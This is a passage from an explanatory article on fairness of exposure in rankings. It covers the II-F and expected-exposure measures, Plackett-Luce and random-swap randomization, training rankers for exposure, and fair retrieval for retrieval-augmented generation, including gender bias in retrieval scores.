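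The description of the experiments doesn't include drawing several rankings for the same user. If each user had one fixed list of ten, the disparity was the same for every system, because the squared exposures of ten positions with γ = 0.8 always add up to 2.75. The constant term was the same too. In that case only exposure relevance could vary, so II-F had to follow relevance, as it did.

The result is still a useful warning because many recommenders return fixed lists, and for them II-F adds almost nothing to an ordinary relevance measure. But it doesn't show how well II-F works on the randomized systems for which Diaz and colleagues designed it. In the tests on film recommenders, which did use randomized rankings, disparity and relevance both fell as randomness increased.

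The disagreement with measures of fairness alone has another cause. Those measures, such as the Gini index of inequality, capture how evenly recommendations are spread over the whole catalogue across all users combined. II-F measures how evenly each user's relevant items share that user's attention. If most users wanted the same few items, a system could score perfectly on II-F while most of the catalogue went unseen.

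### Measuring fairness and relevance separately

Rampisela and colleagues recommend measuring the fairness and the relevance of recommendations separately. Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025), repeats this advice and tries to repair II-F by rescaling each user's score so that 0 stands for the best fixed list and 1 for the worst. The eight systems tested on the beauty products then score between 0.989 and 0.998 instead of 0.006, which better reflects that almost all their suggestions were irrelevant.

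The rescaling works only for yes/no grades and for systems that do not randomize. It gives a perfect score to a fixed list with the relevant items on top, which violates equal expected exposure whenever two or more items are relevant. In the four-item example, the fixed correct order would score 0 and the ideal shuffle about −0.1, which is outside the scale's range. Rescaling makes II-F easier to read as a measure of relevance, but no better as a measure of equal exposure.

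The thesis also shows how sensitive the repaired score is to missing judgments. When Rampisela treated up to ten more items per user as relevant, all ranked below the top ten, the systems generally scored as less fair, although their recommendations had not changed. The effect was smaller on the film data, where users already had more relevant items.

Diaz and colleagues had already split their loss into disparity and exposure relevance, and plotted one against the other. This partly meets the later advice, and it would have revealed the problem in the 2024 tests, because every system with fixed lists would have had the same disparity. But disparity can't replace the separate fairness measures that Rampisela has in mind, because it measures how concentrated attention is for one query or one user, and includes the extra attention that relevant items rightly get over irrelevant ones.

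To recombine the two scores, Rampisela works out the best combinations of fairness and relevance that a dataset allows, then measures how far a system is from a chosen point among them. EE-AUC summarizes how one ranker performs as its randomness changes, whereas this distance measures a system as it is. The evaluator must choose the point, and so decide how much relevance to give up for fairness.

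## Randomized rankers: how they work, what was found and who uses them

Diaz and colleagues used two methods to randomize the output of ordinary rankers, which score each document and sort by score.

### Plackett-Luce sampling

*Plackett-Luce sampling* fills a list one position at a time. Each document has a weight, and its chance of taking the top position is its share of the total weight. The system then removes the chosen document, recalculates the others' shares and draws again for the next position until it has placed every scored document.

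In the 2020 paper, a document's weight is its retrieval score raised to a power α, which controls the amount of randomness. At α = 0, every weight is 1, so the result is a uniform shuffle. At large α, the highest-scoring document remaining is drawn almost every time, so the original order returns. The table shows how likely each of three documents is to be ranked first.

| Score | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 1,000 |
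|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33.3% | 40.2% | 53.1% | 100% |
| 0.79 | 33.3% | 39.7% | 46.8% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 33.3% | 20.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

At α = 10, the two documents with nearly equal scores share the top position almost evenly, and the third rarely reaches it. The choice of α determines how close two scores must be to count as a tie, which the principle doesn't specify. The shift from tie to non-tie is gradual. Documents with exactly equal scores share positions equally at any α, so a large α would produce the ideal system if the scores matched the relevance grades perfectly.

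### Random swaps

The other method ignores the scores. It starts from the original list and repeatedly swaps the documents at two random positions, with a fixed probability of stopping before each swap. If that probability is 0.5, half of all searches return the original list and a quarter return it with one swap. Shuffling 100 documents thoroughly takes roughly 230 swaps or more.

Because the positions are random, the top document is as likely to trade places with the hundredth as with the second. Diaz and his coauthors designed this method to do worse so they could test whether their measure would detect the difference.

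### The 2020 experiments

Diaz and his coauthors used two collections. The first was 440 entries to the TREC 2004 Robust track, a shared test with 249 queries and yes/no relevance judgments. The second was MovieLens 25M, which has 25 million ratings of 59,000 films by 163,000 people. Two standard recommenders produced ranked lists from the MovieLens ratings. The researchers randomized the top 100 items of each list and drew 50 rankings to estimate expected exposure, with γ = 0.5.

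On both collections and at every level of disparity, Plackett-Luce sampling kept more attention on relevant items than random swapping did.

Diaz and coauthors also checked whether an older measure would have been enough. Rank-biased precision uses the same browsing model, and its average over the sampled rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with exposure relevance, so the relevance half of the new measure adds almost nothing to that average. The disparity half is new. It had a moderate correlation (0.47 under one browsing model and 0.65 under the other) with an established index of inequality among the relevant documents alone, so it reflects more than the large number of irrelevant documents.

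In a further test, the researchers randomly assigned one of the two randomizers to each of the 440 entries, then ordered the entries by the rank-biased precision of their original, fixed lists. Among entries with the same randomizer, this order agreed well with EE-AUC (a rank correlation of 0.89), but it could not distinguish the two randomizers because the score was computed on the lists before randomization. The test shows that a score for one fixed list is not enough to judge a randomized system, but it leaves open whether rank-biased precision averaged over the sampled rankings would have detected the difference.

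### Training a ranker for exposure

Diaz and colleagues also trained a neural network on exposure directly. The obstacle is sorting. A network learns by gradient descent, which makes small changes to its settings in whatever direction lowers a loss. But a small change in the scores usually leaves the order of the documents unchanged, so it gives the network no direction to follow. They got around this in five steps:

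1. The network scores every document for a query.
2. The program adds an independent random number to each score, drawn from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and sorts. The result is a Plackett-Luce draw in which each document's weight is the exponential of its score.
3. It calculates each document's exposure from its position, repeats the draw 20 times and averages.
4. It computes the loss λΣε² − (1 − λ)Σεε*, where λ sets the balance between disparity and relevance. With λ = 1/3, this is equivalent to the expected exposure loss.
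5. To find the direction of improvement, it replaces each document's position with a smoothed rank.

The smoothed rank of document d is

Σ 1 / (1 + exp((p(d) − p(d′)) / τ)),

added up over all other documents d′. Here p is a document's share of the total weight after the noise, and τ was 0.1. Each term is close to 0 if d is well ahead of d′, close to 1 if it is well behind, and 0.5 if they are level. The sum therefore approximates the number of documents ahead of d, which is its position counted from 0, but it changes smoothly with the scores. The program uses true positions to calculate exposure and smoothed ones only for the gradient.

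The researchers tested this on MSLR-WEB10k, a collection of ten thousand queries with documents graded on five levels of relevance. They compared networks that differed only in what they learned to predict. The pointwise network predicted each document's grade, and the pairwise network predicted which of two documents was better. The researchers then randomized both networks' rankings with Plackett-Luce sampling.

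| Training objective | EE-AUC | Area for equal exposure of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.229 | 0.112 |
| Pairwise | 0.229 | 0.108 |
| Expected exposure | 0.238 | 0.141 |
| Equal exposure of groups | – | 0.178 |

Direct training raised EE-AUC by 3.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. On the group task, the gain was 59% over the pointwise network. The groups were three bands of PageRank, a score for web pages based on the links that point to them. The result shows that a ranker can learn to spread attention across categories of pages, but it is not evidence about fairness to groups of people.

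### Later training methods

Later researchers also train on average exposure but change the goal or the gradient. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) presents a method for giving groups equal exposure on average while keeping results relevant. Fairness to individual items is the special case in which each item is its own group.

*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead of a smoothed rank. The program draws rankings and adjusts the network to make the better ones more likely. To learn more from each draw, it uses every remaining document's chance of being drawn at each position, not only that of the document drawn. It also estimates exposure separately from the loss, so a developer can write a new loss in a few lines of code.

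When measured on ordinary relevance, the method reached an NDCG of 0.4815 on a larger version of the MSLR collection, against 0.4788 for the best alternative with the same number of samples. It needed about a third as many passes through the data. On three fairness losses, all based on proportional exposure, it did about as well as the alternative. The experiments did not include the loss from the 2020 paper.

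Shortly before publication, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that their gradient mistakenly did not account for the chance that a document might miss the top ten. They published a corrected formula but had no time to rerun the experiments, so the reported results come from the faulty version. They have added the method to RAX, Google's public library for training rankers, which makes it easier for companies to try.

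Search engines already randomize some rankings, as Diaz and colleagues noted, but they do so to collect less biased click data. That requires much less shuffling than sharing attention equally would.

### What randomization costs

Because scores are imperfect, sampling from them can lift worse items above better ones. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, trained a ranker on academic search data from the 2020 TREC fairness test. These were their results for full-length lists:

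| Method | NDCG, top ten | Expected exposure loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score | 0.348 | 24.7 |
| Singh and Joachims's linear programming | 0.302 | 24.5 |
| Plackett-Luce sampling | 0.269 | 24.7 |
| Random shuffle | 0.249 | 24.9 |

Plackett-Luce sampling lost most of the ranker's advantage over a random shuffle without improving fairness. When the lists had only ten places, it did lower the loss from 7.22 to 6.24, but a random shuffle lowered it almost as much, to 6.29. The comparison with the 2020 paper is limited because the target exposure was proportional to relevance and the results cover only one level of randomness. A higher α would have kept the rankings closer to the sorted list.

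An average can also hide how bad a single list is. Ganguly (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, analysed how much one random draw can change the quality of the results. In the simplest case, the only relevant document in a list of 20 starts at the top and moves to any other place with equal probability. Its reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by its place in the list, falls from 1 to 0.14 on average. If the document starts in tenth place, the average change is only about 0.12, so randomizing is riskiest where the original ranking was best.

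Ganguly tested a more general formula on three randomized systems from a 2022 TREC test. The formula's predicted limits held for most draws, but it tended to underestimate the largest changes in quality.

How users respond is less clear. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) reports a user study in which average satisfaction was 0.79 with the original result lists and 0.65 with randomized ones. In *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*, Han, Shah and Saelid (2021) showed people real Bing pages beside versions with more diverse results. Participants preferred the originals overall because they found them more relevant. Both studies changed the relevance of results near the top, whereas an ideal system only reorders items of equal relevance.

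In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) studied a film recommender that mixed in extra films to learn more about users' tastes. It picked these films at random, according to Microsoft Research's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*. Users' satisfaction suffered little as long as the recommender didn't add too many. This suggests that people tolerate some randomness, but it doesn't show how they react when they repeat a search and get the results in a different order.

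### Equal on average, unequal each time

When γ = 0.5 and a system orders two tied items by coin toss, one item still gets 0.5 more exposure than the other in each search. Over N searches, the gap between their average exposures has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 0.25 after four searches, 0.05 after a hundred and 0.005 after ten thousand. Exposure therefore evens out quickly for popular queries, but much less for rare ones. If a recruiter searches only once for candidates for a job, two equal applicants have the same chance of being ranked first, but whoever is ranked second gets less attention.

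A system that remembers its earlier rankings could alternate the two items, which closes the gap after every second search. Biega and colleagues' earlier method similarly makes up for past shortfalls in attention. Diaz and colleagues left the connection between such methods and their own to future work.

### Retrieval for language models

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search system finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Usually only the top few documents go to the model. If four shoe companies have equally relevant pages and the model receives two, a fixed ranking always leaves out the same two companies.

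Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, tested randomized retrieval in this setting. They combined three retrieval methods with four language models into twelve systems and ran them on seven tasks that require answers tailored to a user's past documents. They counted a document as useful if giving the model that document alone improved its answer. For each query, they drew 100 rankings with Plackett-Luce sampling, passed the top five documents from each to the model and averaged the quality of the answers.

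They also replaced the browsing model. The five documents that the model receives each have an exposure of 1, and all others have 0. If ten documents are useful, each has a target exposure of 0.5. If five or fewer are useful, each has a target of 1, and a fixed list that includes them all gives them equal exposure in any order.

Kim and Diaz give detailed results for two of the tasks, one using news articles and the other academic papers. With the most randomness, answers got worse for all twelve systems on both tasks, by 0.03 to 0.20, from starting scores between 0.22 and 0.67. With mild randomness, all twelve systems did at least as well as with a fixed ranking on the news task, and eight of the twelve did on the academic task. Most of the gains were not statistically significant, but outside the most random setting, the only significant loss was 0.02.

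Fairer retrieval therefore does not have to make answers worse. Kim and Diaz suggest that shuffling sometimes removes a distracting document or brings in a useful one that the fixed ranking had missed. The study's design may also have contributed to this result. On the news task, 31% of the documents were useful, a far higher share than in web search, so a random choice did less harm. The comparison also sorted results by their measured disparity, so different levels of fairness may have been compared on different queries.

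To study citation, Kim and Diaz used a second language model to judge whether each retrieved document supported the answer. Fairer retrieval generally spread credit for supporting the answer more evenly among documents, but the answers drew on a smaller share of the documents supplied. When few documents were of much use, credit could be more concentrated than exposure. They also warn that if providers earn money when a system uses their documents, randomization could lead to some being paid for irrelevant documents.

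### When the scores are biased

Randomizing a ranking does not correct bias in the scores behind it. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for role models and leading figures in various fields. The model answered from a set of Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. Tikoo compared four ways of choosing five biographies for the model, with 80 trials of each. One used Kim and Diaz's random sampling, another reserved about half of the places for women, and a third adjusted the sampling at each step to bring women's exposure close to half.

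| Method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Correctly cited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random sampling | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Reserved places | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Sampling adjusted for gender | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Plain random sampling did not differ significantly from the fixed ranking. The retrieval scores ranked men higher, and sampling in proportion to those scores preserved that pattern. If all the biographies in a field were equally relevant, the 2020 paper's principle of equal expected exposure would give women about half of the exposure. The sampler missed that target because the biographies' scores were not equal.

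Adjusting for gender achieved near-equal exposure, but the share of correctly cited answers fell to 61%. Reserving places caused no such drop but left women well short of half, partly because their biographies could still be placed low in the list. The test was small and used one language model, so the effects may differ in size on other systems.

### Readers who do not follow the browsing model

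Dehghan and McDonald (2026) point out in *Who Benefits from RAG?* that browsing models made for people do not directly apply to a language model, because it processes all the documents it receives. Like Kim and Diaz, they assign every retrieved document the same exposure.

The assumption that a language model attends equally to every document in its prompt may also be wrong. According to *Attention Basin* (2025), language models give more attention to some positions in their input than to others, and the pattern can be measured for each model. The paper's method puts the most relevant documents where the model attends most. If attention is this uneven, two documents in the same prompt can have quite different exposure. Kim and Diaz kept their inputs short to make equal attention more plausible, and they acknowledge that the assumption gets weaker as inputs get longer. Their citation measure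 avoids the assumption because it examines the model's answer.

Position can also poorly predict human attention when an item stands out, such as a paper with far more citations than the others on the page. Heuss and colleagues argue that it is then impossible to tell whether a ranking policy that includes such lists is fair.

Different sets of rankings can leave each item's chance of appearing in each position unchanged, so Heuss and colleagues search for a set in which fewer items stand out from their neighbours. On ten-item lists from the 2020 data, their method cut the chance of showing a list with an outlier from 39% to 20%, with almost no change in relevance or expected exposure loss. However, they identified outliers by citation counts and did not observe whether readers looked at them more.
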